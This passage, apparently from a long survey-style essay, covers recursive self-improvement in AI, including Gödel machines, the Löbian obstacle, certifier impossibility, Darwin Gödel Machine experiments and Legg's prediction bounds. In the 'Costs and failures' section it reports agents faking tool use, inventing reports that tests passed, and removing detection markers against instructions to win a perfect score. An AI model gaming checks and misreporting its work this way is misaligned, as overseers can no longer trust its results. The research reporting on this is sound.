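In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from an earlier version of Lu's paper. They write that under that paper's assumptions, no amount of internal revision yields the "qualitative capability jump" that many accounts of self-improvement take for granted. They add that internal revision might make a system recursively self-improving, but not without limit.

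An earlier version of Lu's paper, *The computational boundary of inference*, encouraged this reading. In it, Lu warned against treating repeated internal revision as a qualitative ascent and presented training as the main practical route to a higher level, without claiming that any real training run reaches one. In the current version, Lu proves that a finite training file can't provide such an ascent and states that closure puts no limit on practical improvement.

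The current version is right about this, because 𝒞(A) ignores time and memory. For example, a simple program can decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most a million characters in some proof-checking language. It generates every text up to that length and checks each one. With 100 different characters there are about 10^2,000,000 texts, so the program is useless. An AI system that always answered the same question correctly in an afternoon would be far better at it than any mathematician. Yet both programs decide the same computable task, so an agent that rewrote itself from the first into the second would stay in the same class.

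Closure doesn't even rule out improvement without end. In another of Lu's examples, an agent has a slow method for some computable task. It works out the answers for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stores them in a table. The range of questions that it can answer quickly then grows forever, while the agent stays in 𝒞(A). This is a dull kind of improvement, but it is enough to show that an agent can improve without bound inside one class. (The example assumes unlimited memory, as the theorem does.)

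Chen and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds only if a "qualitative" jump means deciding uncomputable tasks. None of the forecasts described so far depends on such a jump. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to design machines better than people do, and there is no evidence that people do anything uncomputable when they design machines. Chen and colleagues also say that no impossibility result in their survey limits the impact of bounded self-improvement when people set the direction.

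Yampolskiy gives an argument that seems to rule out deliberate self-improvement. Suppose a program R can't solve some problem. If R rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, then R has solved it, with the rewriting as part of its method. That contradicts the assumption, so R can't produce a version that solves the problem.

The argument works if "can't solve" means "would never solve, however long it ran", but then it only restates the closure result. People usually need answers by a deadline. Suppose R takes a year to rewrite itself and the new version answers any question of a certain kind in a minute. Someone who needs an answer within an hour gets a good one from the new version but none from R.

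### Hall's question about a threshold for learning

Better programs may exist inside 𝒞(A) without a particular agent ever finding them. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether learning has a threshold of ability at which a learner can keep improving itself without limit, similar to universality in computing. A machine that can only add will never run a chess program, but a universal machine can run every program, and a better machine can only run them faster or with more memory.

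A machine needs more than the ability to carry out any algorithm in order to improve itself. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) prove that a language model can carry out any algorithm by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and show that this is possible even for untrained models with random weights. Lu points out that these constructions need unlimited storage and exact responses to encoded rules. According to Lewandowski and colleagues, training makes it easier to find a prompt that produces a desired computation. An untrained model could run a self-improving program if somebody supplied one, but it could not come up with one.

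Sceptics call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". They could point to fifty years of learning programs that started well and then stopped improving, the best known being Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. Systems that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and more general systems "learned" only when people programmed them. Hall accepted that many machines had failed in this way, but questioned whether every possible machine must.

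Part of this record is now out of date. Hall noted that research on programs that write programs had largely died out, and expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly writing more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code by May 2026. They also describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of a language model's training without human involvement, over four rounds and several weeks. It came eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. AI systems can now do work at which the older programs failed, though four rounds can't show that improvement continues indefinitely.

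Hall considered two other arguments against a threshold. One is that no known mind has passed it. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and individual humans don't keep getting cleverer forever. The other is that a learner needs built-in assumptions to learn quickly, and the stronger these are, the narrower the range of things it can learn. Any learner fast enough to be useful would then be too specialised to improve indefinitely.

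Hall's answer to both was the scientific community. A single scientist has limited memory and a limited lifespan, and may cling to a mistaken assumption. A community can try many assumptions at once, and a maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, sometimes turns out to be right. Hall saw no upper bound on what science could learn in the long run. Anyone who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could build a community of them, so Hall concluded that unlimited learning is possible.

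The history of science is good evidence that improvement can continue for centuries, but weaker evidence that it never stops. Science has also had a steady supply of new instruments, measurements and people. In Lu's notation, it is a system with A ⊕ E, where E keeps supplying new observations. Its history is therefore better evidence about an AI company that runs experiments than about a program that rewrites itself in isolation.

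Hall kept the threshold separate from speed. If computers kept improving at the rate of Moore's Law, the program behind the first human-level AI would run 1,000 times as fast ten years later. It could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes without becoming any better at learning. A learner above the threshold might still improve slowly. Hall thought unlimited feedback would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and therefore expected any takeoff to be slower.

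### Other limits on computation

Even a learner above Hall's threshold might run into another limit, and Yampolskiy's survey lists many candidates. The speed of light, quantum noise and gravity limit how much computing a given amount of matter can do. Some tasks also leave no room for improvement once solved. Researchers have worked out perfect play in checkers, for example, so no future program can play it better.

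The survey also reports that the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann places human-level intelligence no higher than Σ₂, the class of questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some computable condition holds?" One example is whether there is an input on which a given program never halts. Σ₂ includes the halting problem and many other problems that no program can decide, so it is a looser limit on programs than closure. Wiedermann also expects future machines to be much faster and more reliable than people at solving the problems people can solve, which is compatible with an intelligence explosion.

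Other obstacles concern self-knowledge. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and a mind might become harder to understand faster than it became better at understanding. Yampolskiy adds that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving no room to record the result. This would be a serious problem if improvement required a complete simulation of oneself. But programmers routinely use a compiler to compile its own source code without such a simulation, and an AI system can run a modified copy of itself on another computer and measure its performance. Whether such tests can be trusted is a harder question. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell from a program's code whether the program is intelligent.

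Yampolskiy thinks computers are probably still very far from the ultimate limits, so self-improvement that must eventually stop could first produce something people would regard as superintelligent. The survey doesn't estimate how far away the limits are, and leaves open whether a self-improving system would take seconds or years to reach them.

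## Whether a system can verify that a change is an improvement

A self-improving system has to decide which changes to keep. The strictest rule is to keep a change only after proving that it helps. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical machine that follows this rule.

### The Gödel machine

The machine runs a program p with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program p itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then repeats these steps:

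1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would rewrite some or all of p.
2. It looks for a proof that running the candidate now gives higher expected utility than leaving p as it is.
3. If it finds one, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace anything in p, including the searcher.
4. If it doesn't, the search continues.

The proof only has to show which option is better. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine has to avoid hunger, its fridge is empty at 8 pm, and the shops close at 8.30. The machine can prove, without working out the best route, that setting out now is better than staying at home, so it rewrites its plans for the evening and leaves the details until later.

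Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" in the sense that it is better than leaving p as it is and continuing the search. The value of continuing already includes any better rewrite the search would find later. Suppose one rewrite would raise the machine's reward by 5 but rule out another, worth 50, that the search would find next week. Making the first rewrite now would be worse than waiting, so a machine with true axioms couldn't prove that it is better.

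The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. If they wrongly imply that pressing a lever will give reward forever, the machine may prove that it should delete the rest of its program and press the lever. The theorem also compares a rewrite only with what this searcher would find if it kept searching. It doesn't imply that the searcher will find anything, so a machine that keeps its first program forever also satisfies it.

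The task and the axioms determine how often Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would find useful proofs, and he thought that people usually can't know this in advance. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to change the code. For other tasks, one can show that no proof of any improvement exists.

Schmidhuber gave a guarantee about the search, which runs many short proof-writing programs and gives longer ones less time. If the programming language has 32 instructions, a proof-writing program of 20 instructions gets 1/32²⁰ of the search time. The search may therefore take up to about 10³⁰ times as long as that program would take alone. At a billion billion steps a second, 10³⁰ steps take more than 30,000 years. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to be much faster, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof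 that the rewrite is an improvement. This guarantee is too loose for a forecaster to derive a rate of improvement from it.

Schmidhuber was not worried about improvements that have no proof, because in such cases "humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong, because programmers improve software every day by trying a change and seeing whether it works.

### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that requires proof before acting faces a problem when it builds a successor that does the same. Suppose machine A acts only after proving, from a set of axioms F, that the action is safe. A considers building B, which is cleverer but uses the same axioms and the same rule. A could try to reason that B will act only if F proves the action is safe, that whatever F proves is true, and that B's actions will therefore be safe.

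A can't prove the middle step in general because, by Löb's theorem, F proves "if F proves S, then S is true" only if F already proves S. A can therefore trust B's proof of S only when A could have proved S without B. This defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor, because A can't check all of B's decisions in advance.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose F proves "if S is provable, then S is true", where "provable" means provable from F. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true". The following reasoning can be carried out inside F:

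1. Suppose L is provable. Then "L is provable" is provable too, since checking a proof is mechanical.
2. L and "L is provable" together imply S, so S is provable.
3. By the starting assumption, S is true.
4. So if L is provable, S is true. This is exactly what L states, so F has proved L.
5. F can now also prove "L is provable", and with L this gives S.

Löb's theorem holds for any statement S, so if F proved that all its own proofs were trustworthy, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this result to self-modifying AI and called the problem the Löbian obstacle. It affects the Gödel machine whenever the value of a rewrite depends on what a new proof searcher will later prove. Schmidhuber correctly points out that a proof in favour of a rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to, but Löb's theorem makes such a proof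 harder to find.

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor weaker axioms. If a machine A uses a formal system F plus the extra axiom "whatever F proves is true", A can approve a successor that uses F alone. That successor can't approve another that uses F. A machine that starts with a hundred such extra axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can approve a line of only a hundred successors. The successors' axioms get weaker at every step, even if the successors become faster and better informed.

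A system can also settle for less than certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2013 work by Paul Christiano and others, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and accepts very small errors. The paper calls this a partial escape, and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Another option is to change the logic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Löb's theorem applies only to a reasoner that believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything its logic proves. Standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and computer science make all three assumptions and become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem.

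These are all attempts at Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which means reasoning about a smarter agent without being able to predict what it will do. The programmers of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, or they could play as well as it does, but they can still expect it to win. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, standard decision theory handles this badly because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. A smarter successor then couldn't work out anything from that knowledge that the agent didn't already know. The results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above a fixed threshold.

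Programmers trust a chess program because of its record, and an AI company can trust a new model for the same reason. The Löbian obstacle therefore matters to people who want a guarantee that an AI's goals will survive many rewrites, but it doesn't limit how far or how fast a system can improve without that guarantee.

### The candidate that is good if rejected

Moser and colleagues drop the requirement of proof and ask whether any automatic procedure could judge changes correctly. A certifier is a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed change to a system. A perfect certifier would accept every improvement and nothing else.

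Their first theorem rules this out even for a very simple measure of quality. An agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be an agent that outputs 0, and let V be any certifier. As in the proof about the halting problem, someone can then write a candidate q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for. If V accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If V rejects q, q outputs 1 and is an improvement. (A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain its own text in the way q needs.)

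The same argument works for almost any measure that depends only on what an agent does, such as its expected reward or the share of exam questions it answers correctly. The only requirement is that some possible agent scores higher than another.

A certifier can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. Requiring a proof, as the Gödel machine does, is a more useful way to avoid accepting bad changes, as long as the axioms are true. But Moser and colleagues show that any such certifier misses infinitely many real improvements, because a program can list everything that a set of axioms proves but no program can list all the true improvements. Some changes are improvements only because the old agent runs forever, and there is no general way to confirm that it does.

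A developer may not need to judge every candidate, since one good candidate would be enough. In the second theorem, a searcher receives the code of a program that generates proposals and has to return an improvement whenever the proposals include one. Moser and colleagues construct a generator whose first proposal is an improvement only if the searcher doesn't choose it. The other proposals are copies of the old agent, so the searcher must fail.

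For a shorter argument, suppose the generator keeps proposing the same candidate. A perfect searcher would return that candidate if it was an improvement and report failure otherwise, so it would be a perfect certifier, which can't exist.

Letting the certifier flip coins doesn't avoid the problem, even though q can't compute how the coins will land. Suppose such a certifier always finishes and gives the right verdict on every candidate with a probability of at least two thirds. An ordinary program could then simulate every possible sequence of coin flips (eight sequences for three flips) and return the verdict with the higher total probability. That program would again be a perfect certifier.

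Keeping the certifier's code secret makes q harder to write, but a candidate that defeats the certifier still exists. Moser and colleagues exempt human reviewers because a person isn't a program that always finishes. But the theorem would also apply to any reviewer whose verdicts a program could in principle reproduce, which weakens the exemption.

### How much is new beyond Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to every property that depends only on what a program computes. Unless all programs have the property or none do, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it. Once the old agent p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues accept that this makes their first theorem close to a restatement of Rice's.

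The paper claims that its impossibility results go beyond Rice's theorem in two ways. First, it constructs the candidate that defeats the certifier, whereas Rice's theorem states only that no perfect procedure exists. But a standard proof of Rice's theorem constructs a counterexample in the same way. Second, it adds a theorem about searching, but the argument from a repeated candidate shows that this follows from the result about certifiers. The paper doesn't claim new mathematical techniques, and describes its main contribution as a precise model of self-improvement with an automatic check. Its results about limited tests add more than the impossibility results do, because real developers use limited tests.

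### Tests with a time limit

The impossibility disappears if the developer limits both the test and the number of candidates. Suppose a candidate counts as successful only if it outputs 1 within a million steps, and the developer considers at most 1,000 candidates, with a time limit for generating each one. A program can then run each candidate for a million steps and return one that beats the old agent on this measure, if there is one. A candidate can't use the earlier trick of doing the opposite of the verdict, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself, and the search takes longer than the million steps it is allowed.

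The guarantee covers only the limited measure. Moser and colleagues give a chain of changes in which that measure rises every time while the agent gets worse. Here is their construction with ten tasks:

| Version | Right within the time limit (measured score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
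| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version completes one more task quickly and gets one more task wrong. The test accepts all five changes, although the final agent can do only half of the tasks the first one could. This can happen without any candidate exploiting the test.

The example is contrived, since the first agent gets everything right but scores zero. It shows that accepted changes can do harm, but not how often they do. A longer time limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with one. These retests take calendar time, which matters to a forecaster. If the work that matters takes an AI system a week, a full test takes at least a week, however many copies run in parallel. A developer who uses an hour-long test instead can go through generations faster, but has less reason to believe that each one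 is better.

### Improvement by fallible tests

None of these theorems prevents a system from improving by using tests that are sometimes wrong. No program can find every bug in every other program, for much the same reason that no certifier can be perfect, but programmers find bugs all the time. The candidate q is also very unusual because it contains a copy of the certifier, unlike an ordinary change such as a better tool for searching files. Forecasters need to look at experiments to learn how often real tests are wrong and what resources they require.

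*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. The system starts with a simple coding agent that uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few working descendants. Another model reads records of the agent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it passes, and sometimes another 140. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

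After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

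Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of its tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the one to change | 23% | 14% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the one to change | 39.7% | 30% |
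| Full system | 50% | 38% |

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. A run in which the first agent made every change still gained 19. The improver never got better in that run, so the process was not recursive. The 11-point difference suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents, but the comparison wasn't equal, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the run with a fixed improver about $10,000. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not luck.

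The archive mattered even more because it kept versions that scored below their parents. Two of these were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, and a certifier that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both. For this reason, a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which agents to develop based on the scores of all their descendants so far. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true long-run productivity, measured through its descendants, would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. Real systems have to estimate that productivity from a limited number of tests.

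### Costs and failures

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Many of the changes were bad, leaving only 51 per cent of the new agents able to edit code at a basic level.

A change that made things worse also scored well on the tests. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from pretending to use tools. The language model sometimes wrote out an invented command and its invented result, including a report that all tests had passed. The researchers detected this with markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score of 2 by removing the markers, against instructions, so the check no longer found anything wrong. Another scored 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which made this sort of cheating less common but didn't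 prevent it.

It is also unclear how general the improvements are. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent. But when the best Polyglot agent ran on two other models, the gains were only 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three of 225 tasks each. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, though gains this small seem weak support. Repeatedly selecting agents by their scores on the same tasks can also favour agents that suit only those tasks.

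Chen and colleagues find in their survey that self-improvement has worked best where there is a strong check, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, and worst where a model relies on its own evaluation of its work. Forecasters should therefore be careful about extending results from coding to fields where good work is harder to recognise.

### Later systems

Newer systems have reached much higher scores, partly because they started with better language models. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares its failures on several tasks, or compares its attempt with that of an agent from another line of descent, before changing its code. With the language model fixed, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 78.3 per cent for the same system on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 56.7 per cent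 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The two systems used different language models, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

Developers have also changed how they test. AIDE², described in the same paper, keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, an AI reviewer comments on each task before the full test. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports that this reviewer evolves along with the coding agent. A changing reviewer could give more useful reviews, but it is also a less stable standard.

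ELITE, a system described by Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, uses no task tests while improving itself. An agent writes several separate changes to its own code, inspects them, and combines the compatible ones. The only automatic checks were whether the code ran and kept its basic functions, and performance collapsed without them. On 60 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, ELITE's score rose from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3 per cent on the same tasks, leads of less than two tasks. ELITE took about a ninth as long as the former and a third as long as the latter.

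So a system can improve a lot without proving that its changes help or measuring its progress. Most likely, the language model had already learned a lot about designing coding agents and could recognise a sensible change by reading it. If so, the gains may stop once the agent's code reflects what the model has learned. The researchers still needed ordinary tests at the end to find out that the agent had improved.

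Liu and colleagues stress that high scores don't prove that the improvers themselves are getting better. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the system also rewrite the procedure that produces its changes. But a fixed language model limits what better code around it can achieve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could rewrite its own training code and produce a new model. Testing such a change would require training a model, so each test would cost far more than $350 unless a small trial run could predict the result.

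## Why no simple program can predict everything

An AI system that could predict the effects of changes to itself would need fewer expensive tests. It would also need fewer experiments if it could predict how a drug or a chip design would turn out. A short program that learned to predict everything would therefore be a good starting point for an intelligence explosion. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal prediction method in 1964, but no computer can carry it out. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that computable prediction methods can't be both simple and very general.

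### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It gives each program p of |p| bits the weight 2^(−|p|). If x is the string seen so far, M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes M(x) as the probability that a universal machine prints something beginning with x when its program is random bits. Solomonoff induction assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next symbol being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

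Suppose the symbols so far are 10101010 and only two programs fit. A 20-bit program prints 10 over and over, and a 30-bit program prints 10 four times and then only 0s. The shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives a probability of about 99.9 per cent that the next symbol is 1. (In reality, infinitely many programs fit any data.)

Solomonoff induction makes only finitely many errors on any sequence that a program can generate. Suppose the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, and the method always predicts the likelier symbol. M, the weight the method gives to the data so far, never falls below 2^(−K), because that program always fits the data. M starts at no more than 1, and each error at least halves it, because the symbol that appeared had at most half of the weight. K + 1 errors would push M below 2^(−K), so there can be at most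 K. The method therefore makes at most 1,000 errors on a sequence from a 1,000-bit program, however long the sequence is.

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* derives a bound of this sort. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar one for probabilities. The method's probability for the correct symbol falls short of 1 by amounts that add up to at most K ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program. If the sequence is partly random, like the tosses of a biased coin, the predictions approach the true probabilities, as long as a program can compute those probabilities. None of these bounds limits when the errors come, so the method could get a trillion symbols right before its last mistake.

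A computer can estimate M(x) by adding each program's weight once the program has printed x. As with K(x), a short program that is still running may later change the estimate. In the example, the 30-bit program might print its first nine symbols in a second while the 20-bit program takes a year. The estimated probability of a 1 would then be zero for a year before rising to 99.9 per cent.

The predictions are therefore limit computable, though *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the estimates need not get closer to the right value at each step. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point, and Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the method loses its guarantee if a computable rule decides when to stop.

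### Putnam's diagonal argument

In an argument published in 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable learning machine can eventually recognise every pattern that a program can generate. Rudolf Carnap had been trying to define, by formal rules, how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took such rules to be a design for the "cleverest possible" learning machine, which would have to be computable and also eventually recognise every such pattern.

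For any computable predictor, there is a computable binary sequence on which it never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. Because the predictor is computable, a program can generate this sequence by running the predictor on the symbols so far, adding whichever symbol it gives the lower probability, and repeating.

For example, suppose a predictor always expects the last symbol again. It is wrong at every step on 101010…. A programmer could replace it with one that copies the symbol two places back, which soon gets 101010… right but has a bad sequence of its own. So does a combination of the two:

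| Predictor | Sequence on which it is always wrong |
|---|---|
| Copy the last symbol | 101010… |
| Copy the symbol two places back | 11001100… |
| Use whichever of these rules has made fewer errors, or copy the last symbol if they are level | 100100100… |

(Each rule predicts 0 when there is no earlier symbol to copy.) Some other simple program can easily predict all three sequences, but adding it to the combination only produces another computable predictor, to which the same argument applies. Making the predictor guess at random doesn't help much either, because a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and output the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

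Putnam thought scientists had a better method, which was to use the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. If someone eventually proposes the right hypothesis, this method will settle on it. Sterkenburg argues that the method has no real advantage over Carnap's rules. If a program proposes the hypotheses, Putnam's argument applies to that program and the method together, and if people propose them, the machine has outside help.

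### The complexity of a general predictor

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measured how complex the sequences that a predictor fails to learn are. Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making errors, however much time, memory and data it uses.

A program for the bad sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and instructions to run it and write down the opposite of each prediction. Suppose these instructions take 200 bits, whatever the predictor is. A predictor with a complexity of 10,000 bits then fails on a sequence with a complexity of at most 10,200 bits. So every computable predictor fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself.

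Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn its bad sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the bad sequence's complexity is also at most K(p) + 200, so K(p) must be greater than n − 200. For example, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself have a complexity of more than 999,800 bits.

Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. Some number h of the programs of up to n bits print symbols forever. A predictor that contains h can run all the programs side by side and wait until h of them have printed one symbol more than it has seen. It then copies the next symbol from the first program on its list whose output fits the data. Programs that stop printing or print something wrong eventually drop out. For n = 1,000, h takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor is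 a short program of fixed length.

This proves that the predictor exists but doesn't show how to build it, because no program can compute h for every n. If one could, the predictor would only need to store n, which takes a few dozen bits at most. It would then be far too simple to learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

### Worst cases and unlimited patience

Legg's bound applies only to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that consists of a million coin tosses followed by endless 0s.

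Sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence that some program can generate, provided the program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one whose output matches those symbols to predict the next. It can therefore learn the output of almost any process that a real computer could carry out. But after 100 symbols, it may need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next prediction.

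A program can generate sequences that a predictor predicts badly by running the predictor and reversing its answers, so a faster predictor fails on sequences that are faster to compute. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) likewise note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a rival predictor can do this in about the same time as the original takes, and outperform it without limit. A short program can predict more patterns by running for longer, but no computable amount of time lets it predict them all.

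An AI system seems unlikely to come across its bad sequence by accident. Someone could build one for a language model by running the model and, at each step, writing down the word to which it assigns the lowest probability. The result would probably be gibberish. The program that generates the sequence contains a copy of the system it defeats, as does the candidate program that defeats a certifier.

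Legg's definition of learning is also a poor guide to how useful a predictor is. It counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it makes a trillion errors and then no more, but not if it keeps making one error every million symbols. The second predictor is better for almost any practical purpose.

The impossibility result also weakens if a predictor only has to compete with a smaller class of predictors. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, considers primitive recursive predictors, which are programs that compute how many times each loop will repeat before starting it, so they always finish. Some are far too slow to run on any real computer. Leshem constructs a single computable predictor whose average regret against any one of them falls to zero or below in the long run, on every sequence.

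Leshem's predictor combines the forecasts of primitive recursive predictors, giving more weight to those that have done well. It adds new ones gradually, with number 10 joining at step 55 and number 100 at step 5,050. This is possible because a program can list all the primitive recursive predictors, whereas no program can list exactly those predictors that always finish. Leshem's predictor still does badly on at least one sequence, but every primitive recursive predictor does badly on that sequence too.

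### Abilities that nobody can prove

Legg's theorem about proofs concerns statements of the form "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". If a formal system can express such statements and proves only true ones, then beyond some value of n it can't prove any of them, even though infinitely many are true.

The reason is that a program could search through all the system's proofs until it found one of these statements for a given n, and then print the predictor p. Suppose the system's rules and the search code take 700 bits, and the number n = 1,000 takes another 20. If the search succeeded, p's complexity would be at most 720 bits, because this 720-bit program would print it. But the earlier bound of n − 200 implies that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits must have a complexity of more than 800 bits. The search must therefore fail, so no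 such proof exists in the system. Legg estimates that the limit for reasonable formal systems is on the order of 1,000.

Suppose an AI system replaced itself only after proving that its successor could learn every sequence up to some higher complexity. This process would have to stop at a complexity of around 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text, even though more powerful predictors exist. Trained language models take up gigabytes, and their developers never needed such proofs. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat the theorem as a limit on what AI systems can do.

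More modest claims can still be proved. Legg proves that the very slow predictor learns every sequence within its time limit, and a Gödel machine might prove that a faster subroutine is worth having. But a forecaster can't expect a proof that a particular successor will be a powerful general predictor. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and forecasters would then have to rely on measurements too.

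### Whether a short program could explode

Some people have hoped to write an elegant program for intelligence that its programmers would fully understand. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Wyeth imagines such a program with careful comments explaining the rules that make it go "foom", slang for a sudden explosion of ability. Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex seems to rule this out, because such a program would be short.

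This argument fails if the program can change as it learns. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One commenter on the essay asked whether the source code of an intelligent machine would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". Code that contained all such facts would be enormous, but code for a learner that discovers them might be short.

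In *Paradigms for computation*, Wyeth points out that language models become very complicated by absorbing a huge amount of data before they have to learn anything from a prompt. Unlike ordinary training text, the sequence in Legg's proof is built to make every prediction the learner makes wrong, starting with the first symbol, so it never gets any helpful data.

A trained model is at most about as complex as its training code, its data and any random numbers used in training combined. If the code takes up a million bits and the data ten trillion, nearly all of the model's complexity can come from the data. Legg's theorem still applies to the trained model, but the sequences the model must fail on may be far more complex than the training code.

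Wyeth also describes a short program that reads the first part of its input as the code of a learner and runs that learner on the rest. The program can act as any learner, so its length doesn't limit what it can do, but someone has to supply the learner. The example shows that Legg's theorem doesn't rule out a powerful short program, though it gives little reason to think that one could become powerful by itself.

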